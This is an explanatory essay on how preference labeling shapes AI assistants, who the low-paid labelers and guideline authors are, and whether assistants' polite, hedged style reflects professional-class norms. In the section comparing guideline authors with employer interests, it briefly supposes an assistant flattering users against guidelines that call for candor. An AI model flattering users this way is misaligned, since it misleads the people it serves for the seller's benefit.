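# Low-Wage Data Labelers and Professional Guideline Authors: Who Sets the Norms of AI Assistants

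## How preference labeling works and who does it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece by choosing a likely continuation of what came before. Companies train them in several stages. In one stage, people read two or more answers to the same question and mark the better one, a task called preference labeling. Labelers include the people who do this task and those who write or rate single answers for training. Most work for outside contractors and follow written instructions. Guideline authors, who may work for the AI company or the contractor, write those instructions and so decide what labelers should count as better.

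People often remark that AI assistants write like educated office professionals, politely and with plenty of hedging. Press reports, meanwhile, have described workers in Nairobi who label data for AI companies for less than two dollars an hour. If both accounts are right, the labelers' own norms may count for little, or labelers may have more in common with professionals than their pay suggests. The model may also have learned this style from its training text before any labeler saw an answer. Choosing among these explanations of the assistants' style requires knowing how labelers' choices change a model, and whether the people making those choices do in fact work where the press reported.

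### What a comparison does to a model

Training starts with an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model is given a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough repetitions, the model can continue a legal brief, a recipe or a forum argument in the matching style, but it has no consistent style of its own yet. It may answer a question or follow it with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

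Next, labelers write demonstrations. For a prompt such as "explain a mortgage to a teenager", a labeler writes the reply a good assistant should give, and the company trains the model on thousands of such pairs using the same next-piece method. The model now answers questions, roughly in the style of the demonstrations. Most people can tell which of two answers is better much faster than they could write either one.

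The company has the model generate several answers to one prompt, and a labeler chooses between them. Labelers usually go through some screening first, as they did when OpenAI built InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Even many thousands of choices cover only a tiny part of what users will ask, so the company trains a reward model on those choices. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model, altered to output a single numerical score for any answer to any prompt.

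The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A is formal and carefully qualified and scores 2, while answer B is blunt and scores 1. The difference of 1 gives A a 73% chance of being picked. Training widens the gap a little if the labeler picks A and narrows it if the labeler picks B. The adjustment is about 2.7 times as strong when the labeler picks B, because that choice was less expected. Repeated over the whole set of comparisons, these adjustments settle on the scores that best fit the labelers' choices.

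Two properties of the formula affect whose norms get through. It uses only the differences between scores, so the reward model's only standard for a good answer comes from the choices in the data. It also usually gives each answer one score for everybody. If half the labelers always chose the formal answer and half always chose the blunt one, the two answers would get equal scores, which would not show that the labelers disagreed. A reward model trained on a mixed workforce therefore reflects a blend of preferences, weighted by how many labels each group supplied, and this blend may not match any labeler's own preferences.

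In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, this process tends to produce odd text that scores well but reads badly, so developers subtract a penalty, with its strength set by a number usually written β, for drifting from the model produced in the demonstration stage. If training reached its theoretical optimum, the odds of answer A over answer B would equal the starting odds multiplied by e^((s(A) − s(B))/β).

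This expression puts the labelers and the earlier text on one scale. Say the starting model writes the blunt answer ten times as often as the formal one, and the score gap is 1 in favor of the formal one. With β at 1, the odds shift by a factor of 2.7, and the model still writes the blunt answer almost four times as often. With β at 0.25 the factor is about 55, and the formal answer becomes more than five times as common. So the same comparisons can leave an inherited habit in place or overturn it, depending on a setting that engineers choose. (A popular variant, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant on the comparisons directly. It rests on the same two formulas.)

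Comparing answers also gives labelers less influence than writing them. A labeler who compares answers can only reward what the model has already produced, so if neither candidate is in Nairobi English, the labeler can't select for it. Someone who writes demonstrations can use Nairobi English if the instructions allow it.

### From the AI company to the worker

AI companies rarely employ these workers themselves. Silva's March 2026 study for the Dutch research center SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, counted at least 30 intermediaries that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia with data work. This work includes preference labeling, but also jobs such as marking up street scenes for self-driving cars and testing chatbots for harmful replies. Amazon appeared to use 18 suppliers, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva compiled the list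 from press reports, union statements and company publications, and considers it probably incomplete. Because the list covers all data work, it doesn't show how many firms handle comparisons of assistant answers.

Some intermediaries are outsourcing firms with offices and shifts, and others are online platforms that distribute tasks to a crowd. Arends (2026), in *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, contrasts Sama, a San Francisco firm that employed people in Nairobi, with Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI that pays independent contractors by the task. In some chains, the contract passes through further subsidiaries in India or the Philippines before it reaches the workers.

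Jobs at outsourcing firms can be insecure. For *The poverty of ethical AI* (2023), Muldoon, Cant and colleagues visited three Sama centers in Kenya and Uganda in April and May 2023 and interviewed 46 workers and managers. Senior managers told them that most employees might be on yearly contracts, but most workers they spoke to had contracts of one or three months, and a few had contracts of one week. Reported base pay in Kenya ranged from 20,000 to 28,000 shillings a month, about $146 to $205, while Sama estimated a living wage at 27,469 shillings. Sama had arranged most of these interviews, but the researchers also found workers independently, and several of their interviewees called Sama one of the better employers in the industry. Pay had changed little by 2026, when a Sama worker told Arends that she earned 30,000 shillings a month before tax, about $230, after more than a decade at the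 firm.

The contracts matter for the norms of AI assistants as well as for workers' welfare. Workers told Muldoon and colleagues that renewal depended on their scores for speed and accuracy. Because the client defines accuracy, a worker whose contract ends next month has good reason to give the label the client expects, even if they disagree with it. The client can also monitor workers it doesn't employ. Arends's source worked in Meta's software, which tracked her output and her bathroom breaks.

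On the platforms, pay varies with the worker's country. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found one project that paid people for photos and videos of their identity documents: $25 in the United States, $9 in Brazil, and $7 in India, the Philippines and Mexico. She puts average pay for data work in Brazil below $2 an hour. According to Silva, workers in the United States who trained Google's model through the contractor Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour in 2023. The tasks differ, so this comparison is rough, but Silva also cites surveys by Fairwork, a research project on platform labor, in which crowdworkers in poorer countries had substantially worse conditions even on the same tasks for the same client.

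Large clients hold most of the power in these relationships. Silva found that a single technology company can account for 14% to 48% of a contractor's revenue. Google supplied about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, and Google quickly moved to cut ties with the firm. OpenAI was also winding down its work with Scale AI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025). Within about a month, Scale AI had announced cuts of 200 employees and 500 subcontractors.

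The people who label data for an assistant can change quickly while the company that commissions the work stays the same. If labelers' personal norms largely set an assistant's voice, that voice would probably change noticeably when the company switches contractors. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they seldom know which contractor worked on which model.

### What the Kenyan workers did

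Much of the public picture of labeling comes from reporting on Nairobi, especially one TIME article. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama from November 2021 onward. About three dozen workers, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, read and labeled the passages. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama disputed part of this, putting hourly earnings at $1.46 to $3.74 after tax and saying that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

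Those workers read passages one at a time and sorted them into categories, which OpenAI used to train a detector of toxic text. OpenAI built the detector into ChatGPT to keep such text from users, and told TIME that the work also helped remove toxic material from training data. This was not preference labeling, and Perrigo's account does not describe the workers comparing an assistant's answers. The detector can block an answer, but it does not affect how formal the other answers are or whether they hedge.

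The labels could still reflect a narrower norm about what counts as hate speech or sexual violence, but even here the workers did not make the final decision. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence if a character resists sex at first and later reciprocates. The documents Perrigo saw contain no reply.

Sama cancelled its OpenAI projects in February 2022. In January 2023, it announced that it would leave language work and content moderation by March to concentrate on computer vision, which involves training systems to interpret images and video. Muldoon and colleagues found mostly computer vision work when they arrived that spring. Although conditions at Sama after this shift are good evidence about data work in general, they are rather poor evidence about who trained chatbots to converse.

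The same caution applies to Sama's later contract with Meta. In February 2026, Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers that they had watched intimate scenes recorded by Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. They labeled images and video from the glasses to train Meta's systems to interpret such footage, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Meta ended the contract within two months. On April 16, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi, most of them on the Meta work, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). The Next Web reported that they had six days' notice. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that it had not been told of any failing, and a labor organizer accused Meta of punishing the workers for speaking out. In November, Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama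 Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported, based on a letter to creditors, that Sama was winding down and selling its assets.

The glasses contract may have included some judging of answers. Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) lists speech alongside images and video, and English News in Levels' *Meta Under Fire After Contract Ends* (2026) reports that the workers also checked whether the AI had responded adequately to users' queries. English News in Levels is a news site for language learners, so its report is weak evidence. If it is right, some people in Nairobi were rating an assistant's replies in 2026, and the two kinds of work overlapped there more than the headlines suggest.

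### How much preference labeling is offshore

*Microwork in Egypt* (2026) says that technology companies in the North typically outsource training and annotation work to the "Majority World", meaning the poorer countries where most people live. Silva also says that much of the labor happens in the Global South. Both claims are about data work as a whole. The public record on particular developers is patchy, and only part of it concerns assistants.

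| Developer | Where the documented workers were | What they worked on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | United States, through Appen and GlobalLogic | Gemini and AI-generated search features | Silva |
| Google | Philippines, through Scale AI | Data for self-driving cars | Silva |
| Meta | Dublin, through Covalen | Services that include AI training | Silva |
| Meta | Nairobi, through Sama, until April 2026 | Images and video from smart glasses | The Next Web |
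| Meta | Brazil, through Appen | Fact-checking of posts and advertisements | Dias |
| OpenAI | Kenya, through Sama, 2021–2022 | Toxic text for a filter | Perrigo |

The clearest cases of people paid to improve an assistant's text are American. The Dublin workers may be another rich-country case, though "AI training" could mean several things. Most of the documented work in Kenya, Brazil and the Philippines did not involve improving an assistant's text.

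The table records where somebody talked, which depends on unions, reporters and the law, so it doesn't show that preference labeling is mostly done in rich countries. The American workers at Appen had the support of the Alphabet Workers Union, and the Dublin workers drew attention by going on strike in January 2026. Dias found that workers elsewhere often sign non-disclosure agreements and see only a project's nickname, so a person in Brazil may compare chatbot answers for months without knowing whose chatbot it is. Company addresses don't help much in locating the workers either. Of Silva's 30 intermediaries, 20 have their headquarters in the United States, but many firms of this type recruit all over the world.

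The available figures are too broad to show how many Americans work as preference labelers. The National's *AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025) quotes an Oxford Economics estimate that the data-annotation industry supported "earning opportunities for nearly 200,000 people" and another 9,000 full-time jobs. The estimate covers annotation of every kind, and an earning opportunity may be a few hours of tasks. Scale AI, which has an interest in a large figure, commissioned the study.

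AI companies mostly don't disclose who labels their data. Silva notes that in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which human annotation services they had used for their models. At the time of Perrigo's 2023 report, OpenAI did not name its outsourcing partners either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 for transparency, using criteria that include the sources of human-made training data and the instructions given to the people who make it. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque topics. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI scored 14. Anthropic and xAI were among six companies for which the researchers had to gather the information themselves.

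The researchers changed their criteria between the two years, which may explain some of the fall. They also found that companies were withholding facts they had previously published. These scores can't be converted into a percentage of labelers whose location is secret. The index gives no geographic data for Anthropic and xAI to compare with the table, and Silva's supplier counts for Amazon and Microsoft don't show who worked where on which model.

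Low-wage workers abroad do a great deal of the data work behind AI products, but there is no good public evidence on whether they make most of the comparisons that shape how assistants answer. This matters for any argument about class. If a large share of preference labelers are Americans earning $14.50 an hour, it is less surprising that assistants have the manners of an American office, although $14.50 an hour is not a professional salary. Companies are also moving toward expert labelers, so even full disclosure of who labeled data for the models of 2023 would not describe the people who judge answers now.

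## The claim that assistants speak for the professional class, and the objection from who labels

A class account of AI assistants traces their habits to the class position of the people who shaped them. It holds that assistants write like office professionals because this manner belongs to a social class, and people of that class gave it to them. The class is usually called the professional-managerial class, the name the American writers Barbara and John Ehrenreich gave it in 1977. The name has since become a loose insult for educated liberals, so the Ehrenreichs' original definition needs explaining.

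### A class between owners and workers

*The professional-managerial class* (Ehrenreich and Ehrenreich, 1977) begins with a puzzle about the American left. Marxist theory at the time recognized owners, workers and a shrinking remainder of shopkeepers and farmers. Teachers and engineers owned no business and lived on salaries, so many on the left counted them as workers. Yet such educated people made up most of the left, the industrial working class was fairly quiet, and the same theorists still said "middle class" in conversation.

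The Ehrenreichs concluded that capitalism had produced a new class of salaried mental workers who do not own the means of production. The main function of this class is "the reproduction of capitalist culture and capitalist class relations", meaning that it keeps the social order going. Teachers, social workers and advertising writers do this fairly openly, while engineers and middle managers do it less visibly, by organizing production in ways that keep workers from controlling it. In a footnote, the Ehrenreichs define culture as a group's total "solutions and responses to everyday problems and situations", and they list machinery among the ways of passing it on. A chatbot that answers everyday questions fits this definition better than anything the Ehrenreichs could have had in mind.

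The Ehrenreichs required members of a class to share both a place in the economy and a way of life, including education, family ties, work habits and beliefs. As evidence that professionals did, they pointed out that children of professionals mostly married each other and were more than twice as likely as working-class children to enter professional jobs. They put 20 to 25% of Americans, about 50 million people, in the professional class and 65 to 70% in the working class. They also warned that the concept of class describes society as a whole and stops being useful when people expect it to predict every individual's ideas.

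Professionals meet workers as their teachers, managers or social workers. The Ehrenreichs considered these relationships antagonistic even when they were kind, and called the professional's hold over a client "benign domination". Professionals also came into conflict with owners. They justified their authority by objectivity and special knowledge, and many came to believe that experts should run society instead of businessmen. In 1907 the professor Edward Ross proposed to "turn over the defense of society to professionals". Critics say AI assistants express some of this outlook, including trust in experts and a preference for smoothing over conflicts.

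### The dispute over whether it is a class

Walker's *Between Labor and Capital* (1978) collects replies to the thesis, including a chapter whose title offers "middle strata" as the alternative to a class. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright classified the competing positions and defended his own in *Varieties of Marxist Conceptions of Class Structure* (1978).

Some writers count nearly everyone who earns a wage as working class. Charles Loren put about 90% of Americans in that class. Francesca Freedman included middle managers, because even their high pay does not buy enough stock to make them capitalists. On this view, a guideline author in San Francisco and a labeler in Nairobi belong to the same class, so class can't explain why one should have more influence on an assistant than the other. Wright replies that a class this broad has no common interests, since it includes both managers who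 control other people's work and workers who don't control their own. Nicos Poulantzas defined the working class more narrowly, excluding mental workers among others, which by Wright's estimate left no more than about 20% of working Americans in it.

Wright answers that some jobs lie between classes. He distinguishes control over investment, over the physical means of production and over other people's labor. Capitalists have all three and workers have none. A middle manager directs labor but has little control over investment, and so shares some interests with both capitalists and workers. An employee with real control over her own work but no subordinates is between the workers and the self-employed. Wright calls these positions "contradictory locations within class relations", and Wright (1984) describes them as lying in more than one class at once.

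He has two objections to the Ehrenreichs. The first is that they define a class by its function. A typist on a military base works for an institution that helps keep the class order in place, so a strictly functional definition would make the typist a professional. The second is that nurses and top executives, whom he takes the Ehrenreichs to put in the same class, hardly share fundamental interests. This example is wrong, because the Ehrenreichs put top executives in the ruling class and say that nurses can't be classified as a group. A school counselor and an engineering manager would have been a better example.

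The typist is a useful comparison for labelers. If labeling helps build a machine that spreads professional culture, a functional definition puts the labeler in the professional class along with the people who write the rules. Wright would ask what each of them controls. He counts people with considerable skills and credentials as workers if they lose all control over their labor once hired, and he also counts supervisors who only pass on information from above. That covers most labelers, and probably many team leaders at contractors. Someone who decides what a rubric (a written list of grading criteria) rewards has some control over her own work and over the work of labelers at another company. Wright's test therefore separates labelers from guideline authors more clearly than the functional definition does, but a charge about assistants' manners and opinions also needs the Ehrenreichs'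 idea of a class culture.

### What the outlook would look like in an assistant

A model can imitate a truck driver or a bishop on request, so evidence of its own outlook has to come from its defaults, meaning its tone, framing and refusals when the user hasn't specified how it should respond. *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations* (Rama and Airoldi, 2025) found class patterns in how chatbots play people of different occupations, which is a separate matter from how they respond by default. Defaults also have to be compared with how different groups of people respond.
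Polite answers, for example, are a mark of professionals only if professionals answer the same question more politely than other people do.

Register, meaning a variety of language tied to a setting, is the easiest mark to measure. The register at issue is that of a work email, with standard grammar, complete sentences and no slang. Schneier on Security's *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* cites a University of Coruña study in which machine-generated text had a narrower vocabulary and a narrower range of sentence lengths, averaging 12 to 20 words. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) lists "delve" and "meticulous" among ChatGPT's favored words. Both findings show that the language is uniform, but not that it is formal. Anthropology News is more relevant to the claim because it links ChatGPT to "Standard Language Ideology", the belief that there is one correct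 way to speak English. But it also calls that belief extremely pervasive among English speakers, which makes it a poor marker of one class.

Hedging is harder to interpret, because careful speakers of any class hedge when unsure. It would suggest a professional manner if an assistant wrote "in many cases" or "it depends" about things it reliably gets right. Referring people to credentialed experts is stronger evidence of a professional outlook. A person with a bad landlord could go to a lawyer, a tenants' union or a neighbor who beat the same landlord last year, and an assistant with that outlook would mostly suggest the lawyer. This fits the Ehrenreichs' description of professionals, who claim knowledge that only long training gives and accept judgment only from other members of their profession.

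The philosopher Dan Williams makes a related claim about knowledge in general. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him calling language models "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts after social media took it away, a change Roper welcomes. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* discusses an article that supports a similar contrast with data from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey. An assistant may also side with experts because they are right, so questions where experts have no special knowledge, such as how strictly to raise a child, are a better test of whether assistants speak for the professional class.

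The complaint about a counseling or human-resources tone rests mostly on examples. *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine* (2023), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, opens with a statement that Vanderbilt University's diversity office drafted with ChatGPT after a shooting at another university. The statement included the phrases "caring for one another" and "a culture of inclusivity". The example shows that ChatGPT can write such a statement well enough for an office to send it out, but not that it uses this tone by default, since a request for an institutional condolence calls for it. In *An Anatomy of AI Criticism*, Potash (2026) had Claude write a book and found "anodyne optimism" and the rhetoric of corporate management in it. That is a close reading of a single manuscript, and its assigned topic, how AI can improve human lives, invites optimism.

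Assistants' political opinions, at least, have been measured. UnHerd reported in December 2022 that the researcher David Rozado had given ChatGPT several political orientation tests and got broadly left-liberal answers. In 2023 the conservative magazine The American Mind cited research that placed early ChatGPT close to "establishment liberals". Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* later gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that all except Grok had changed little in response to Washington's shifting politics.

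Commentators on the left have a different complaint. ZNetwork's *ChatGPT and the Ideology that Sustains Capitalism* reports that ChatGPT, when asked about skill shortages, recommended more flexible labor law and less regulation, among other things. The article calls this the ideology of the ruling class, although the same list included better pay. An assistant could well be liberal on culture and friendly to employers on labor law. But "establishment liberal" and "ruling class" name different culprits, and a quiz score can't show which is right. None of these examples compares the assistant's answers with those of professionals and non-professionals to the same questions, so the claim that its answers reflect a particular class is still commentary.

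### The argument and the objection

Stated in premises, the simplest class account runs as follows:

1. Assistants show these marks by default.
2. Labeling shapes an assistant's defaults.
3. So the labelers' class explains the marks.

UnHerd made part of this argument when it suggested that ChatGPT may have picked up political bias as a side effect of training on human feedback. Anthropology News wrote that OpenAI hired only 40 contractors "to align ChatGPT's values with their own". Labelers' choices can in principle shape an assistant's values, although engineers decide how strongly the labels count. But the conclusion that assistants speak for the professional class also depends on two unstated assumptions, that labelers choose by their own norms and that they belong to that class. Anthropology News assumes the first when it writes "with their own".

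The objection from who labels targets the second assumption. Sama's workers in Nairobi, with their low pay and short contracts, don't look like members of the professional class, and neither do the Americans who trained Google's model for $14.50 an hour. If people like these supply the judgments, the assistants' professional manner must come from somewhere else.

But pay alone doesn't prove this. The Ehrenreichs allowed for a wide range of incomes within their class. The publisher's introduction to their later essay, *Death of a Yuppie Dream*, describes the struggling graduate, deep in debt and either unemployed or working part-time for little more than the minimum wage, as a new American icon. A labeler with a degree and no steady contract is in much the same position. The nature of the work doesn't prove it either. Roth, in *A New Class Theory*, reads the Ehrenreichs as giving a theoretical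 basis for the familiar split between mental and manual work, and labeling consists of reading and judging, which are mental work.

The Ehrenreichs' remarks on de-skilling are more helpful. They meant breaking a professional task into routine pieces that need little training, which they thought typical of jobs on the border between professionals and workers. Judging writing used to be a job for editors and teachers, but a contractor can now divide that work into thousands of short comparisons with instructions. Some of this work is more routine than the rest, since a physician who rates medical answers uses far more of her training than someone who checks whether an answer is polite.

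The objection is strongest when it concerns control. Whatever their education, most labelers don't decide which answers count as good, and they can lose their work if they often depart from the client's standard. Most of the documented Kenyan work was not preference labeling, but even if the labelers were all American graduates, it would still be unclear whether they were expressing their own norms or following someone else's.

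### Four versions of the class account

The argument could still hold if labelers do judge by their own norms and the ones who matter are professionals or close to it. In that case, labelers from professional backgrounds should choose the formal, hedged answer more often than other labelers given the same instructions. Companies could check this in their own data if they recorded labelers' backgrounds.

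A second version of the claim is that the professional class sets the norms through guideline authors, who define a good answer for labelers to apply. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called this kind of influence symbolic power. If this version is right, labelers should reward hedging where the guidelines call for it, even if they find it tiresome. The marks of the professional class in assistants' answers should also follow the text of the guidelines fairly closely, and habits that the guidelines never mention should be weaker. Labelers' low pay is no objection to this version, since badly paid people can apply a professional standard accurately.

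Labelers and guideline authors may also agree because both went through similar schools. The Ehrenreichs wrote that "culture has a memory", meaning that habits can outlast the economic position in which people acquired them, and an educated labeler could have the manners of a profession without ever working in it. If so, schooled labelers should prefer the formal answer even without instructions, and those in Nairobi and San Francisco should agree with each other more than with their less-schooled neighbors. This explanation stretches the word "class" a good deal, because such labelers share part of a culture with professionals but not their place in the economy, and so meet only half of the Ehrenreichs' test.

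The last version of the claim is about the employer. A company that sells an assistant to hospitals, schools and law firms wants answers that offend few customers and attract few lawsuits, and it may want professional manners for the same reason a bank expects them from its tellers. If so, the marks should be strongest where a bad answer costs the company most, such as in medicine, and should differ between an office assistant and a companion app from the same firm. The Brookings result counts against a crude form of this view, in which companies adjust their chatbots' opinions to whoever governs in Washington. Grok is an exception, however, so it remains possible that a company can change its chatbot's politics when it wants to.

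Guideline authors work for the employer, so the second and last versions are easy to confuse. They differ when professional ethics conflicts with sales. A good doctor tells a patient unwelcome news, while a company that wants the patient to come back tomorrow may prefer flattery. If an assistant flatters its users despite guidelines that call for candor, the company's interest is the better explanation. The Ehrenreichs also thought professionals and owners often wanted different things.

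### Two rival explanations

Labelers may also influence an assistant in ways that nobody in the professional class intended. Suppose many labelers come from a country whose business English often uses a word that is rare elsewhere. If they use that word in demonstrations, or slightly prefer answers that contain it, the assistant may start to use it everywhere, even though no guideline author asked for it. This explanation fits particular words and phrases better than a whole outlook. To support it, researchers would need to find a habit that is common among the labelers but rare in both the guidelines and the training text.

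Another view is that the professional manner comes from the training text, and so was in the model before any labeler saw an answer. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, compares large models to writing, print and internet search, which all give people access to what others have already produced. CFOtech UK's *The dominant dialect… and why ChatGPT thought I was a man* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade press, adds that the web grew out of universities, defense labs and engineering communities. The web also contains forum quarrels and recipes, so this view needs a reason why the professional manner prevails. One possible reason is that an assistant's job is to answer strangers' questions, and the people who write long, careful answers to such questions are disproportionately professionals.

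Three cases separate most of these explanations.

| Source of the marks | Labelers of another class, same guidelines | Guideline authors of another class, same company | The model before any labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers' class | Marks change | Little change | Weak marks |
| Guideline authors' class | Little change | Marks change | Weak marks |
| Shared schooling | Change only if the new labelers' schooling differs | Change only if the new authors' schooling differs | Weak marks |
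| Employer's interest | Little change | Any change is temporary, because the company corrects it | Weak marks |
| Labelers' own habits | Particular words and phrases change | Little change | Those words and phrases are rare |
| Original text | Little change | Little change | Marks already strong |

An assistant's professional tone may have several sources. Its vocabulary could come from labelers, its referrals to doctors from a company's lawyers, and its long sentences from the web. A single test of "professional tone" would then fail to separate these causes.

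## How instructions and quality control carry norms to labelers

Guideline authors can set an assistant's norms only if labelers apply a standard they didn't write and may not share. Companies that buy labels try to ensure this from hiring onward. They select people who already judge as they do, tell them what to reward, check the results, and stop giving work to people who often depart from the standard. The case that labelers pass on other people's norms rests on these controls and is strong, although much of the best fieldwork concerns pictures of streets and cars, not chatbot answers.

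### From hiring to dismissal

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to lend money to his brother, and a labeler has to choose between two answers. One is "No, you won't see it again." In the other, the assistant discusses the brother's finances, suggests a written agreement and adds that the decision is a personal one. The labeler would give the first answer herself, but the client she is labeling for prefers the second.

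Screening is the first control, and it happens before a labeler sees any answers. *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 labelers in India, 10 people who managed labeling work in various countries and 12 practitioners who used labeled data. Most of the labelers marked up images and video for self-driving cars. Applicants did sample tasks and often had to write short computer programs, though none of the 25 needed to program on the job. They also needed a bachelor's degree in engineering or technology, which one manager described as a quick way to check literacy and computer skills. This requirement brings in people with similar schooling, so they may share some of the client's norms before they receive any instructions.

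Instructions tell the labeler what to look for. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang did several weeks of fieldwork at two image-labeling firms, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews there and at other companies. One client had sent the Sofia firm a PDF with step-by-step instructions for marking damage on cars. The client had also built the software, in which labelers chose the damaged part from a fixed list. With a list like this, a labeler who thinks another feature matters more has nowhere to record it.

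Worked examples help where a rule is vague. "Be balanced" could favor either answer about the brother, but a labeler who has seen five sample pairs in which the client chose the more cautious answer knows to do the same. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a 2019 project in which researchers gave labelers instructions along with about 100 comparisons the researchers had made themselves. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on preference labels.) Examples can also pass on a guideline author's unstated preference for a certain tone.

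While a labeler is working, the client can mix in gold items, which are test items with a correct label fixed in advance. If labelers can't tell which items are tests, they have reason to treat every item as one. One technical lead told Wang and colleagues that their team hid such tests at random among ordinary tasks to see how labelers were doing and find those who might be struggling.

Agreement scores compare labelers with one another and need no answer key. If two labelers each match the client's standard with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they make the same choice between two answers with probability

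p² + (1 − p)²

With p at 0.9 they agree 82% of the time, and with p at 0.6 they agree 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Low agreement therefore flags careless labelers, but also careful ones with unusual views. High agreement doesn't show where the shared standard came from, since two labelers may agree because they read the same guidelines or because they had similar teachers at school.

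At the Indian firms, a quality analyst then reviewed every label, with one analyst for every four or five labelers. A senior analyst checked a random sample, and the project manager checked the work again before delivery. Accuracy at that point was usually around 98%, and some firms demanded no errors at all. Labelers had to redo rejected work on top of their daily target, so they soon learned which judgments meant extra work.

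Finally, a labeler can lose pay or work. On crowdwork platforms, requesters can refuse to pay for labels they reject. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on crowdsourced labeling, cites a finding that 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid. Like the contract renewals at Sama, this risk gives a labeler who prefers the blunt answer good reason to pick the one the client would mark as correct.

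### How OpenAI supervised the InstructGPT labelers

InstructGPT is old by the standards of the field, but OpenAI documented its labeling in unusual detail. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each, which produced 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers could hardly have judged all these pairs themselves.

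Applicants went through four tests, the first three of which measured them against the researchers' own judgment. The researchers labeled texts for sensitive content, meaning anything that might provoke strong negative feelings, and measured how often applicants agreed with them. They did the same with rankings of answers. They then graded applicants' replies to delicate prompts on a seven-point scale. Finally, they asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

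According to the paper's appendix, the much-cited requirement of 75% agreement was a "soft" cutoff on each of the two agreement tests, alongside a writing score of 6 out of 7, and the researchers made the final selection subjectively. Still, 75% was a fairly high bar. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers had agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, although the task was different.

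Labelers who passed the screening received training and detailed written instructions, and they could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers kept the team small to make this communication possible, and labelers praised it in a small survey. A company with thousands of labelers spread over several contractors would find it much harder to let each of them question the people who wrote the rules, so InstructGPT probably shows these controls working under favorable conditions.

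The researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data, then reversed that order for the final evaluations. A labeler with firm views about which matters more would have had to set those views aside in one of the two phases.

The evaluation instructions also included norms from customer service. In borderline cases, labelers were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". The rating form had a box for answers that were inappropriate for a customer assistant, and others for answers that expressed an opinion or a moral judgment. Because the form listed what to look for, labelers could reward office manners without having worked in an office. When the criteria conflicted, the instructions left the decision to the labelers' best judgment.

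Hedging, supposedly a mark of the professional class, may come directly from an instruction. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that such answers arose partly because they had told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", or admitting the limits of one's knowledge. Labelers may then have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model learned to do the same.

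The researchers only suspected this, since they report no comparison with a model trained without the instruction. They also counted the hedging as a mistake, so if their explanation is right, guidelines can give an assistant a habit that their writers don't want. The norm would then have reached the model in an exaggerated form, perhaps because it is easier to notice a hedge than to judge whether the facts call for one.

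OpenAI's researchers wrote, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They explained that they wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions, and added that they stood in for OpenAI as a whole. Anthropology News instead traced ChatGPT's values to the contractors.

However, it is easy to read too much into that sentence, which is the second of four points about whose preferences the model follows. The first is that the model follows the preferences of the labelers, who directly produce the data, and the other two concern OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts for the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also called for more research on how different instructions affect labels and, through them, the model. They reported who wrote the rules but did not measure how much each group contributed.

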